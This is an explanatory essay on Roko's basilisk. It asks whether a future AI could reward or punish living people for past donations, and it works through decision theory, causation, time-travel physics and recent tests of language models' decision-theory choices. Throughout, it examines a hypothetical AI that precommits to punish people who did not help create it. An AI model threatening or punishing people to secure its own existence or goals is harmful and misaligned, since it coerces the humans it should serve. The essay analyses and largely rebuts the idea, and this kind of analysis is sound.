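# Could a Future AI Reward or Punish People for What They Did Before It Existed, Without Time Travel or Brain Simulation?

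## The thought experiment and the question it raises

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment in which a future artificial intelligence punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help create it. A user named Roko posted it in July 2010 on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning, philosophy and AI. The basilisk is a legendary creature that kills with a glance, and the name fits because, in Roko's argument, just learning of the idea would expose a person to the punishment.

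A common objection is that the AI would come into being after the acts it punishes, so it would need some way to affect the past. A common reply is that the AI could punish simulated copies of the people concerned. A second reply is that it could reward or punish the people themselves, since some may still be alive when it exists and records of what they did (payments, donations, messages, posts) may have survived. A tax office can similarly reopen an old return. Whether this would work, and for whom, depends on several conditions that discussions of the basilisk tend not to distinguish. Below, "the later AI" is the AI that rewards or punishes, and "the earlier person" is the human who acted before that AI existed.

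### What Roko proposed

The post appeared on 23 July 2010 under the title "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", according to *Roko's basilisk*, an article on the sceptics' website RationalWiki. The day before, Roko had written about how people devoted to reducing existential risk (threats to the survival or future of humanity) could give everything to the cause without neglecting those close to them. At the time, Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, was working on how to give a superintelligent AI safe goals. One of his proposals was "coherent extrapolated volition", a hypothetical procedure by which an AI would pursue what humanity would want on fuller reflection.

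Roko asked what such an AI might do to people who could have helped fund its creation but hadn't. An AI with humanity's interests at heart would count each day of delay as a loss, because people it could have saved die every day. More donations would bring it about sooner or make a good outcome more likely, and some potential donors would give more if they expected the AI to punish those who held back. Roko therefore suggested that the AI "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks" and who had given less than "100% of their disposable incomes". People who had ignored the problem would not be punished. He added that those who had thought about this argument would be the most likely targets, because they were best able to work out how the AI would reason.

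Roko meant this as a reason not to build such an AI. According to LessWrong's wiki entry on the episode, he concluded that, paradoxically, an AI that reasoned like a utilitarian on behalf of humanity's deepest values would act against those values, so nobody should make one. In the comments, he asked for a different goal that would rule out threats against the people working to reduce the risk. Many retellings wrongly have him urging readers to donate, an easy mistake because the claim "if people build this AI, it will punish those who did not help" can be used to argue either for helping or for never building it. He also suggested a way out for the individual donor, which explains the post's odd title. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality, so a donor who bought a lottery ticket and firmly resolved to give away any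 winnings would, in some branch, have given a fortune.

Most readers were unpersuaded. The main objection was that an AI that already exists gains nothing by spending resources on rewarding or punishing past acts. LessWrong's entry reports that the argument was broadly rejected, which might be discounted because it comes from the community under criticism, but RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, whose editors have little sympathy for LessWrong, also describes extensive refutations in the comments under the post. It adds that some commenters feared that reading the post had made their own punishment likelier. It also cites a 2016 survey of LessWrong's dispersed readership. Of about 1,600 respondents, 79.4% had never felt any anxiety about the basilisk, 8.8% had, and another 11.8% had only because they worried about everything. The respondents selected themselves, and feeling anxious about an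 argument is different from accepting it, but the figures are evidence against the view that the idea gripped the community.

Yudkowsky deleted the post and its comments within hours and banned discussion of the subject. The ban lasted until October 2015. He later explained that he had never thought Roko's scenario was correct and had acted in case some unknown variant of it worked.

### Donors or copies

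Because the ban closed discussion on LessWrong, people learned about the argument for several years mainly from outside accounts, especially RationalWiki's, and the scenario changed as it spread. One change was in who is at risk. IFLScience, a popular science site, quotes Roko's sentence about donors and then extends the threat to anyone who knew of the future AI and did not do enough to help. The blog post *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* describes a threat from the future against people who did not work hard enough to make the AI exist, which is likely to prompt the objection about time travel.

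The other change concerns what the AI does to them. In the summary that opens RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, the person may have died decades or centuries earlier, and the AI punishes a simulation of them that it builds by deduction. The sentence that states Roko's threat doesn't mention a simulation. He wrote of punishing donors, then contrasted a world of plenty for those who had ignored the problem with "a living hell for a significant fraction of current existential risk reducers". On a plain reading, both groups are people alive in 2010 who are still alive after the AI arrives.

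The copies may well go back to Roko himself rather than to later writers. According to RationalWiki's summary of the rest of his post, he suggested that the AI might simulate people to predict their behaviour and then punish the simulations for what it predicted. But the threat as he worded it does not depend on copies, and that affects which objections apply. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* treats the whole scenario as meaningless to anyone who does not regard a copy of themselves as themselves, since such a person has no selfish reason to care what happens to the copy and the AI therefore gains nothing by hurting it. That is a serious objection to the version with copies, but it does not apply to a donor who is still alive and whom the AI can find.

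*Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), a blog post, says the argument rests on at least four premises that hardly anyone outside LessWrong accepts. A version in which the AI acts on living people can drop the premise about copies. It can also drop the many-worlds physics, which Roko needed only for his lottery ticket, but it can't drop the decision theory as easily.

### How a later agent could matter to an earlier choice

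Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose based on what its act would cause. Under logical decision theories, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. These theories include Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, the cryptographer Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, and the later functional decision theory.

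The two approaches lead to different choices in a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Two exact copies of one agent play a single round without communicating. If both cooperate, each gets $10; if both defect, each gets $1; if only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. A CDT agent assumes its choice cannot affect the other player's move. Defecting then pays $15 instead of $10 if the other player cooperates, and $1 instead of nothing if the other player defects, so the agent defects. Its copy reasons the same way, and each gets $1. An agent that follows a logical decision theory recognizes that two copies of one procedure will make the same move. The only possible outcomes are then $10 each and $1 each, so it cooperates.

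The second line of reasoning does not require the two players to exist at the same time, and Roko's idea relies on this. LessWrong's entry reconstructs the idea with two agents called Alice and Bob. Alice lives first and knows exactly how Bob's program will work. Bob will do things she likes if she left him a large sum of money and things she dislikes if she did not. Alice can work out what Bob would do before he exists, so if she is certain that he will exist, she seems to have a reason to pay. Whether the threat is credible depends on Bob's decision theory. If he follows CDT, Alice can see from his program that he will not waste resources responding to a decision she has already made, so the threat is empty. If he follows a logical decision theory, his decision and her prediction of it are correlated, and he might carry out the threat. However, nobody has formally shown that any logical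 decision theory gives in to blackmail, and an agent that predictably refuses to pay gives a blackmailer little reason to try.

Unlike Roko's sentence about donors, the reconstruction has Bob reward as well as punish. Reward and punishment follow the same logic, since each works through Alice's expectation of what Bob will do.

Roko's wording also relied on precommitment, which means binding oneself in advance to a response that one might not want to make when the time comes. An agent that can bind itself to keep a promise against its later interests can bind itself to carry out a threat in the same way. People ordinarily precommit before the other side decides, but the later AI does not exist until after the donor has given or withheld the money. Any commitment therefore has to lie in how its builders design it or in the decision theory it follows, and the donor has to be able to foresee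 it.

### Four requirements

Four conditions must hold for a later AI to reward or punish people for what they did before it existed, and for that prospect to have influenced them as Roko proposed. The prospect of reward or punishment must influence the person's earlier choice. The AI must have a motive to follow through once the act is over, know who did what, and be able to reach the person.

A future AI can influence an earlier person only through what that person believes. Someone who has never heard of the idea cannot respond to it, which is why Roko confined the threat to people who knew. Believing that some powerful AI will exist is not enough either, because the person needs grounds for expecting an AI that responds in one particular way. The same problem arises for Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century case for living as a believer because the possible reward is infinite. The standard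 reply is that other gods are possible, including ones who punish the conduct that the first god rewards. Likewise, other AIs are possible, including one that punishes people for having helped. Unless there is reason to think one AI likelier than its opposite, the prospect gives the person no reason to act either way. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* records that Roko came to accept this comparison in 2020 and agreed that the reply defeats his proposal.

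A person might donate out of fear of a future AI that, once built, never punishes anyone. An AI might also punish people who were never influenced by a threat, either because it wants retribution or because its designers gave it a rule to do so. This would still be punishment for a past act, even though the incentive in Roko's argument played no part in it. The AI's motive for actually rewarding or punishing people therefore needs a separate explanation, whatever those people believed beforehand.

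To apply Roko's own rule, the AI would have to establish that a given person knew about existential risk, how much disposable income that person had, and how much of it went to the cause. Bank records could help establish income and donations, but a payment is at best indirect evidence of what someone knew at the time. Establishing what a person did also doesn't establish what difference it made. The science-fiction writer Charles Stross argued in 2013 that if the AI develops by repeatedly improving a simple first version of itself, people living now have only a remote causal part in its existence, and it makes little sense to hold any one of them deeply responsible for its late arrival. This is a difficulty for a rule based on results, but not for one based only on conduct, such as whether a person gave.

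RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* mentions LessWrong posters who tried to work out how to erase evidence of themselves so that no future AI could build a copy of them. The same evidence can also be used to find a living person in a database. This takes far less information than rebuilding a mind, and a name, an account and a date may be enough.

### Three kinds of earlier person

How the later AI could reach someone depends on what has become of that person by then.

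The simplest case is a person who is still alive when the AI exists. That person has a body and usually a bank account, a home and a legal identity, so the AI could in principle reward or punish them in the ways people and institutions do now. It would not need to make a copy, and the person rewarded or punished would clearly be the one who acted. How many people this covers depends on when the AI is built. A reader who was thirty when Roko posted would be seventy in 2050 and, barring large advances in medicine, dead well before 2110.

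A second group is people who have died but whose brains were preserved, for example by storing them at very low temperatures in the hope of later revival. The organ that held the person's memories and character still exists, in whatever condition the process left it. The AI would have to repair and revive the brain, or map its structure in enough detail to make a brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces how that particular brain worked.

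Most dead people leave no preserved brain, only records such as letters, photographs, accounts, posts and other people's memories of them. The AI could still learn what such a person had done, perhaps in detail. It could honour or blacken their name, or favour or harm their descendants. But to make anyone experience reward or punishment for what that person did, it would first have to create someone to experience it. Records such as a bank statement could not establish whether that someone would be the donor of 2010.

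## Does punishing a past act require backward causation?

In an online forum thread about the basilisk, one participant rejected the scenario, arguing that it assumes backward time travel, which would break causality. Another doubted this because an agent in the present only has to predict what a later agent will do, and may predict wrongly, as people often do. A third accepted that reply for two AIs that know each other's source code, but not for a human. This participant argued that nobody alive today can know a future AI's program, so its threat would be credible only to someone who could look into the future, which would require information to travel back in time.

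The last argument is the strongest, and it can be made more precise. Roko meant the punishment to work as an incentive, so a donation in 2010 has to depend somehow on what the AI does decades later. If it does, a later event seems to be responsible for an earlier one. That would be backward causation, in which an effect occurs before its cause, and it is physically outlandish. If the donation does not depend on what the AI does, the punishment did nothing to bring it about.

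The expectation of a punishment in 2050 can lead someone to donate in 2010, because that expectation already exists in 2010. The punishment itself does not cause the donation.

### Responding to an act and altering it

People and institutions routinely punish or reward acts that are already over, and doing so does not require them to affect the past. A court fines a driver in June for speeding in March, and an employer pays a bonus in January for last year's sales. The institution that responds need not have existed at the time of the act. The United Nations Security Council set up a criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia in May 1993 and gave it jurisdiction over crimes going back to January 1991. Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, dates from 1953 and honours non-Jews who risked their lives to save Jews during the Second World War. Many of them lived to receive the honour.

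Altering the act would be another matter. The driver who pays the fine still broke the speed limit. If the later AI wanted someone who had refused to donate to have donated after all, it would have to act on the past. Discussions of the basilisk easily slide from one idea to the other because "the AI punishes people to make them help" can describe either a penalty for refusing or an attempt to undo the refusal. (The claim that events after a person's death can harm that person meets a similar charge of working backwards, but that is a question about the dead.)

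### What the donation depends on

In the version without time travel, each cause comes before its effect. Someone in 2010 reads an argument about future AI, or studies how researchers plan to build it, and comes to expect that a later AI will reward donors and punish those who refuse. The person therefore sends money, and a bank records the transfer. In 2050 an AI reads the record and rewards the sender. The expectation, not the reward, caused the donation, and the donation helped cause the reward, because without it the AI would have found nothing to reward.

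The money would have left the account in 2010 whatever happened later, because the expectation that prompted the donation already existed. The AI might ignore the record or even punish donors, or its builders might run out of money in 2049 and never switch it on.

Tax policy works the same way. If a finance minister announces that the tax on selling shares will rise in April, some investors will sell in March. If the government then falls and its successor cancels the increase, the March sales will still have happened. The announcement caused them, since the tax rise never took place.

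A defender of the objection could reply that an accurate expectation is different. In the case of Alice and Bob, if Bob were not going to reward payment, Alice would have foreseen this from his program and kept her money. Her payment therefore seems to depend on his later reward. But this dependence need not be causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Backward Causation* (2001) gives the example of a severe overnight frost that covers a lake with ice by morning. Given the circumstances, it seems correct to say that if there had been no ice this morning, there would have been no severe frost last night, yet the ice did not cause the frost. In Alice's case, the design of Bob's program corresponds to the frost, since both her expectation and his later conduct follow from it. LessWrong's entry likewise says that decisions correlated across time generally have some common cause in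 the past. Whether such a correlation gives Bob a reason to reward Alice is a question about his motive.

A person could predict what a future AI will do without receiving information from the future. Astronomers can predict where the Moon's shadow will fall in 2050 because they know how the Earth and Moon are moving now. Predicting an agent's choices is harder, but it doesn't have to involve backward causation either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this in relation to Newcomb's paradox, in which a fortune teller with a perfect record puts money in boxes according to what she predicts a player will choose. She might base her predictions on the player's past behaviour and present state of mind, or her knowledge might be so good that it could come only from the future choice itself. Only the second explanation involves backward causation, and it is tempting because her record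 is perfect. A donor doesn't need predictions that reliable to act on them, just as people insure their houses against fires that they think will probably never happen.

Knowing something about the future is also different from believing it. Lewis (1976), in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, divided foreknowledge into two parts: the person's belief, and the further fact that the belief is correct, and not by accident. Only the belief is wholly a fact about the time when the person holds it. If a donor believes in 2010 that an AI will punish refusal, that belief can frighten or persuade the donor in 2010. Whether the belief is correct depends on what happens in 2050, long after the donor has decided whether to give.

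The forum participant was still right about how little anyone knows. In a 2014 discussion that LessWrong reproduces, Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth, including himself, knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail, even if they tried. But this is ignorance about how a particular machine will work, which ordinary evidence could reduce. If a laboratory published a design and bound itself to build it, people would know more about the resulting AI without any message from the future. Until something like that happens, the AI's actual conduct has very little influence on anyone, because people respond to an AI they have imagined, and the real one may behave quite differently.

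### Could an agent bring about the past?

Some philosophers have argued that it could make sense to act now so that something will have happened earlier. If they are right, the later AI might be able to influence donors without a time machine.

The best-known case comes from Michael Dummett's paper "Bringing About the Past" (1964). A tribe sends its young men on a lion hunt to prove their bravery. They travel for two days, hunt for two days and return over two more, accompanied by observers who report on how they behaved. The chief dances for all six days to make the men brave, so he keeps dancing for two days after the hunt is over.

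Dummett rejected the argument that the chief's last two days of dancing are pointless because the men have already either been brave or not. He replied that the same reasoning would make it pointless to take shelter in an air raid, because either the bombs will kill you or they won't. He proposed a test instead, in which the chief hears that the men were cowards and then tries to dance. If he succeeds, he has evidence that dancing does not go with earlier bravery. If something always stops him, he has evidence that he cannot dance whenever he likes. Dummett concluded that the chief can keep believing both that his dancing goes with earlier bravery and that he is free to dance only if he stops believing that he can find out what the men did independently of what he intends to do. If he gives up that belief, his late dancing makes sense given his other beliefs.

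Garrett (2016), in *Dummett on Bringing About the Past*, agrees that bringing about the past is conceptually no more problematic than bringing about the future, and argues that Dummett did not need to restrict what the agent can know.

Neither view gives much reason to think that the later AI could cause past donations. To punish people for refusing to donate, it must first find out who refused, so it resembles a chief who starts dancing only after he has heard the report. Dummett thought the idea of affecting the past failed in this situation. Garrett would allow the AI to have this knowledge, but his argument does not address a further difficulty. The chief hopes that his dancing is correlated with bravery, whereas the AI punishes only people who did not donate, so its punishments cannot have caused those people to donate. Rewards are correlated with donations, but only because the AI checks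 the record before rewarding anyone.

The standard argument against any effect preceding its cause is the bilking argument, which goes back to Antony Flew and Max Black in the 1950s. Roache (2009), in *Bilking the bilking argument*, describes it as waiting until the earlier event has occurred and then preventing its supposed cause, the later event. If the later event never happens, it did not cause the earlier one. In Black's example, Houdini predicts how a coin will land. Once he has spoken, someone can refuse to toss the coin or place it with the other side up.

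According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this probably proves less than Black thought. If someone stops the toss on one occasion, no toss caused Houdini's words that time, but the toss could still cause his earlier words when nobody interferes. Or perhaps every attempt to interfere would fail, which would be less strange if backward causation occurred only in processes that humans can't control.

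Both replies are reasonable defences of the possibility of backward causation, but they do little to support the idea that the AI's reward in 2050 caused the donation in 2010. People can prevent that reward by never building the AI or by switching it off. The donor's expectation of a reward already explains the donation, and that expectation is the same whether or not anyone prevents the reward.

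According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, backward causation would also require the future to be as real as the present, because an event that does not exist cannot cause anything. The ordinary causal chain does not require this, since an expectation about a future AI can influence a donor even if the future is entirely open and no such AI ever exists.

Physics also offers little support for backward causation. According to the same entry, no observed phenomenon seems to require it, though some physicists and philosophers use it to interpret quantum experiments. In one experiment from 2000, the behaviour of certain photons seems to depend on how detectors register their partners 8 nanoseconds later. The results agree with standard quantum mechanics, and the philosopher David Ellerman has argued that reading them as the future determining the past is a fallacy. Even if he is wrong,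 an effect over 8 nanoseconds between paired photons is very different from a bank transfer affecting what someone did forty years earlier.

### What a time machine would add

The idea that the later AI could have a time machine is not obviously self-contradictory. Cyr and Tognazzini (2024), in *What Time Travel Teaches Us About Moral Responsibility*, report a fairly wide consensus among metaphysicians that the usual objections to the possibility of time travel fail.

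Much of that consensus goes back to Lewis. He separated external time, which is time itself, from a traveller's personal time, which is roughly what the traveller's watch measures. Someone whose watch advances by an hour during the trip may arrive decades before leaving. To be the same person, the traveller who arrives must depend causally on the one who set out, so travel into the past involves causes that come later than their effects. To that extent the people who connect time travel with backward causation are right. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the terms more narrowly and keeps "backward causation" for processes whose own clocks would run in reverse.)

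Lewis's main example is Tim, who hates his grandfather. Grandfather died in bed in 1957, but Tim builds a time machine, travels to 1920, buys a rifle and practises until he is an excellent shot. In 1921 he lies in wait, twenty yards from Grandfather. By ordinary standards Tim can kill him. "The forces of logic will not stay his hand!" Lewis writes. Yet Tim fails, because there is only one 1921 and Grandfather survived it. Perhaps a noise distracts Tim or he loses his nerve.

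Lewis therefore holds that a traveller can affect the past but cannot change it. If Tim was in 1921, he was always part of what happened then, and things might have gone differently without him. Wasserman (2026), in a review that shares the title *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* with Lewis's paper of fifty years earlier, says that travellers help to bring about the history that was. He also covers a dispute over whether Tim really "can" kill his grandfather, though nobody in it thinks that Tim succeeds. The philosopher Kadri Vihvelin says that he cannot in the ordinary sense, because he would fail whatever he tried, and Wasserman agrees with her.

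An AI with a time machine would be in Tim's position. Suppose reliable records show that a certain person gave nothing in 2010, and the AI travels to 2010 to plead with the person or threaten them. The person still gives nothing, because that is what happened in the only 2010 there is. If the visit had worked, the person would have donated and the AI would have had no refusal to punish. A time machine therefore cannot turn people who refused into donors. At most, a visit from the AI could be part of why some donors gave.

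Lewis also allowed for causal loops. In one, a traveller tells his younger self how to build a time machine, and knows how only because he remembers being told. Every step has a cause, although nothing explains the loop as a whole. In the same way, an AI might help create itself by carrying its design back to its first builders. But an AI that could deliver designs to 2010 could presumably deliver money too, so it would have little need to frighten people into donating.

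The basilisk is a self-fulfilling prophecy in which fear of the AI produces donations, the donations help to produce the AI, and the AI then does what people feared. This can look like a loop of this kind even without time travel, but it starts with a belief that people formed from the evidence they had, so every cause comes before its effect. A loop would need the belief to come from the future. In the collection *Time Travel*, Richmond (2022) describes the philosopher Stephanie Rennick's work on that possibility, including how knowledge from the future could produce causal loops much like those of time travel.

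Films often avoid Tim's problem by having the traveller create a new timeline, and Lewis considered this too. In a branching version, Tim kills Grandfather in one branch, while Grandfather lives on in the branch Tim came from. The story is consistent, but Tim has not changed the past, because both branches contain what they always contained. An AI that travelled this way might persuade the donor's counterpart in another branch, but the donor in its own branch would still have refused, and the AI would have been created no sooner. Wasserman similarly argues that a trip to a parallel universe might feel like a visit to one's own past but would not be one.

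A few philosophers think the past could change if time had more than one dimension. In Richmond's collection, G. C. Goddu argues that changing a past event is at least logically possible, and Nikk Effingham models how long such a change might take to spread through a second time dimension. Only this kind of time travel would let the AI reverse a refusal, but physicists have no independent reason to accept that time has this structure. If the AI did reverse the refusal, there would again be no refusal left to punish.

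The machine would also have to reach the right date. In general relativity, travel into the past would follow a closed timelike curve, a path through space and time that leads back to its starting point. In 1988 the physicists Michael Morris, Kip Thorne and Ulvi Yurtsever described how an advanced civilization might create one with a wormhole, a hypothetical tunnel between two places. Suppose someone makes a wormhole in 2100, leaves one mouth on Earth and sends the other on a round trip at nearly the speed of light. Moving clocks run slow, so the travelling mouth might age by one year while ten years pass on Earth. Measured through the tunnel, however, the two mouths age together. A traveller who enters the returned mouth in 2110, when it is one year old, therefore comes out of the Earth mouth in 2101, when that mouth was also one year old. The traveller has gone back nine years, but no trip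 through this wormhole can reach a date before 2100.

Many other models of a time machine have the same limit, because the paths into the past begin only once the machine is working. An AI that built one in 2050 could not use it to visit a donor in 2010. The rotating universe that Kurt Gödel described in 1949 is an exception, because paths into the past run through every point in it without a machine, but astronomers have found no sign that our universe rotates in that way. A wormhole that had existed since before 2010 would also escape the limit, if the AI could find one. However, holding a wormhole open would take matter with negative energy, which nobody knows how to produce in the amounts required. Stephen Hawking also conjectured in 1992 that the laws of physics rule out time machines.

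Rewarding or punishing a living person for an old donation, or for not donating, does not require time travel. Even with a machine that could reach 2010, the AI would still have to find out who had refused to donate, and it would still need a reason to punish them for a refusal it could not undo.

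## Why the AI would carry it out once the act is over

When the later AI reads in 2050 that someone gave money in 2010, the money has already done whatever good it was going to do. If the person gave nothing, punishing them won't fund the research. A reward or punishment would still use resources, such as money or computing power, that the AI could put to another use. An AI that follows causal decision theory (CDT) would therefore do nothing, because responding would cause a loss and no gain.

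The main objection of Roko's first readers was that carrying out the reward or punishment would use resources and could no longer change the act. This applies to almost any goal the AI might have. An AI that wants to prove theorems would have fewer resources left for proving them. One that cares about human welfare would also lose resources by punishing people, and their suffering would count against its goal. The exception is an AI that values the reward or punishment for its own sake.

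### What a policy of carrying out has to earn

A defender of Roko's argument can answer that the AI's general policy matters more than the single act. Some lenders pursue even small debts at a loss, and borrowers repay them because they know this. To test the answer, compare a sincere AI, which carries out what people expect of it, with a bluffing AI, which lets them expect the same and then does nothing. For each person who might help, sincerity pays only if

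r × B > k × c

Here B is the value of the person's help, and c is the value the AI gives up by carrying out its promise or threat. k is the chance that the AI will have to carry it out, which for a threat is the chance that the person refuses. r is how much the chance of help rises when people can tell a sincere AI from a bluffing one.

Suppose B is 1000, c is 10 and k is 0.9, so nine people in ten refuse. The expected loss is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so sincerity is worthwhile if r exceeds 9 / 1000 = 0.009, which is less than one extra helper per hundred people. If 8% of people would help a bluffing AI and 10% would help a sincere one, r is 0.02. Sincerity then gains the AI 0.02 × 1000 = 20, which is more than the expected loss of 9.

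Even that low threshold may be hard to reach, because r leaves out most of the help that fear might produce. Suppose 10% of people would donate out of fear of some future AI, and they can't tell whether it will be sincere. The bluffing AI then gets as much help as the sincere one, so r is 0 and the sincere AI is worse off by 9.

Even a large r would not make a CDT agent respond in 2050. By then it has either received the help or not, so it is choosing between losing 10 and losing nothing. A designer in 2009 could use the formula to judge whether a sincere AI would be worth building. For the AI itself to respond, it needs a benefit that is still to come, a goal that includes responding, or a way of reasoning that considers the whole policy even after the help has been given or withheld.

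### Shareholders, reputations and builders

In a 2014 forum exchange, one participant proposed retelling the basilisk with an enormous reward instead of a punishment. Someone asked why the AI would pay people who had already helped. The answer was that people will help if they have good reason to expect payment, and they can have good reason only if the AI really pays, so it will. Another participant wondered why anyone called this acausal. Someone who buys shares in a company that builds an AI helps to build it, and if the AI makes the company rich, the shareholder gets paid through ordinary cause and effect.

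The reply was that shareholders can count on being paid because a legal system enforces their rights. The law lets people make binding commitments even though they cannot prove to each other how they will behave. Without something similar, an AI that had already received help would gain nothing by rewarding the people who gave it, and an AI that was friendly to all humanity might prefer to help everyone equally.

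The shareholder's case therefore needs no unusual decision theory, but it needs courts that outlast the investment. An AI subject to those courts has a causal reason to pay, since refusing would bring a lawsuit, but an AI too powerful for any court to compel would not. Law also supports rewards much better than punishments, because an investor can hold a contract that promises payment, whereas someone who gave nothing in 2010 broke no contract or law.

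Reputation can also give a CDT agent a reason to respond, as long as other people still have choices to make. An AI that needs investors in 2051 might publicly repay its early donors in 2050. According to LessWrong's entry on the basilisk, agents that others trust to keep agreements without coercion can make many deals that benefit both sides. But a reputation depends on responses that people can see, and it helps only with conduct that the AI still wants. Nobody in 2050 can make the AI arrive sooner. Punishing people for having failed to do so might frighten others into obeying different demands, or persuade them to switch the AI off. An AI powerful enough to ignore that danger probably needs little help from them.

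A simpler suggestion in the same exchange was to design the AI to reward its builders, just as people design any tool to do what they want. The AI would then reward them because doing so is one of its goals. Its builders have an obvious motive to design it this way, since the promise of a reward would attract money and labour while they need both. They could remove the feature once they had the money, but contracts and reputation restrain them as they restrain other companies.

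Building an AI to punish people is harder to explain. Someone might do it out of fear that a rival will build one first and that it will punish everyone who did not help with it. The participant who described this motive saw no strong reason to expect anyone to build such an AI, and without that expectation people would not have this motive.

A CDT agent could also change how it makes decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) point out in *Functional Decision Theory* that, by CDT's own standard, an agent should stop using CDT for future problems in which others predict its behaviour, but keep using it for such problems already under way. An AI that made this change in 2050 would become reliable towards people who study it in 2051, because the change can affect what they decide. The change can't affect what a donor decided in 2010, so the AI might keep every promise from 2050 on and still ignore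 the old donation.

### Newcomb's problem and the hitchhiker

The remaining route depends on how the AI reasons. The standard illustration is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a transparent box contains $1,000 and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A player can take both boxes or just the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put the million in the opaque box only if she predicted that the player would take only that box. She has left by the time the player chooses, and the contents of the boxes are fixed.

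*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) sets out two arguments from Nozick that both seem valid. The first is that people who take only the opaque box usually find it full, and people who take both usually find it empty. With these numbers, taking one box is worth $990,000 on average and taking both is worth $11,000. The second is that the money is already in the box or it isn't, and either way taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. A CDT agent accepts the second argument and usually leaves with $1,000.

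Functional decision theory (FDT), one of the logical decision theories, recommends taking one box. The predictor has an accurate model of the player's decision procedure, so her prediction and the player's choice are like the answers two calculators give to the same sum. CDT's defenders reply that the problem rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that it rewards people for what they choose, however they arrive at the choice.

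The later AI can look up whether the person helped, whereas the player in Newcomb's problem does not know whether the box is full. The AI's position is closer to that of Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers a lift to the city in return for $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce payment but can detect lies with 99% accuracy, and being left behind would be as bad for the hitchhiker as losing $1,000,000.

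In the city, a CDT agent has nothing more to gain by paying. It knows this in advance, so it cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves it in the desert. An FDT agent pays because its decision in the city is what the driver predicted. The earlier formula gives the value of this policy. Agents that would pay get the lift 99% of the time, and those that wouldn't get it 1% of the time, so r is 0.98, B is $1,000,000, k is 0.99 and c is $1,000. On average, the policy gains $980,000 and costs $990.

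For rewards, the donor of 2010 corresponds to the driver and the AI to the hitchhiker. If donors could read the AI's intentions as well as the driver reads the hitchhiker's, an AI that followed FDT would have a strong reason to repay them. The same reasoning could in principle lead it to carry out a threat.

Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to follow through in cases like this. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, published in 1983, a billionaire offers someone a million dollars for intending at midnight to drink an unpleasant but harmless toxin the next afternoon. The person is paid before having to decide whether to drink. Kavka thought that a rational person would then see no reason to drink, and so could not form the intention in the first place. David Gauthier replied that someone who had sincerely formed the intention would be rational to drink. His reply applies less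 well to the later AI, which didn't exist in 2010 and so formed no intention then.

FDT also has an unsolved problem. An agent has to work out what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different output, even though a fixed procedure can give only one output for a given input. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that there is no satisfactory account of this reasoning and call the lack of one their theory's main drawback.

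### What today's language models choose

*Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* reports an informal test from early 2026 in which seven leading language models all took one box in Newcomb's problem. The author then asked whether they would switch if the million became $1,001. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, taking both boxes would then be worth $1,010.01 on average, and taking one would be worth $990.99. Only DeepSeek and Kimi switched. Grok calculated both figures and still took one box. The test used only a few prompts, and the models may have picked up their preference from online discussions of the problem.

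*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. When the prompt did not mention similarity between the players, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. The researchers then gave each model a score for how similar the other player was. Six of the nine went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%, while GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Two models, from the Gemini and Claude families, responded even to scores that were random noise. An AI that made the same mistake might reward people whose choices had never depended on its conduct.

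Training can also change which theory an AI favours. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, a research note from 2026, describes training the model Kimi K2.6 on games against copies of itself. The training scored each answer against the other answers in its group and reinforced those that did better than average. A defector scored higher than a cooperator whatever the mix of answers, so the training favoured defection. Afterwards, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct theory. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had not received this training, each preferred FDT in all 100 trials.

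An AI that takes one box in Newcomb's problem would not necessarily reward an old donation. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news to learn it had performed. Such an agent takes one box but does not pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, because once it is safely in the city, learning that it had lost $1,000 would only be bad news. This limits what can be learned from DTBench, a question set the Kimi researchers also used. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, 407 DTBench questions have correct answers and another 130 test a model's attitudes. The attitude scores compare models with EDT and CDT, neither of which leads an agent to pay. The person who ran the seven-model test suggests trying Parfit's hitchhiker next, which would be more relevant to the later AI.

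### What Alice and Bob have to know

Even an AI that followed a logical decision theory would need a particular connection to the earlier person. In the case of Alice and Bob, the connection is Alice's exact knowledge of Bob's program. LessWrong's entry says she in effect has a copy of the program in her head, which gives Bob a reason to choose as if his choice determined what she foresaw.

Now suppose that Alice has only read a frightening blog post about Bob. Whether she pays depends on the post, and she would have done the same if Bob's program had been different, so carrying out the threat gains him nothing, even under a logical decision theory. Bob also needs to know that Alice understood his program and that her decision depended on what she found. Nobody in 2010 had studied his program, because nobody had written it yet.

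In comments from 2014, Yudkowsky accepted that the most obvious objection, that the AI gains nothing by following through, relies on causal decision theory. Many philosophers and other theorists have challenged the idea that rational agents must always defect in a single prisoner's dilemma, and he thought most of those challenges also weaken the objection. But his own theory requires agents to know a good deal about each other before they can cooperate, even when both want to, and that knowledge is missing here.

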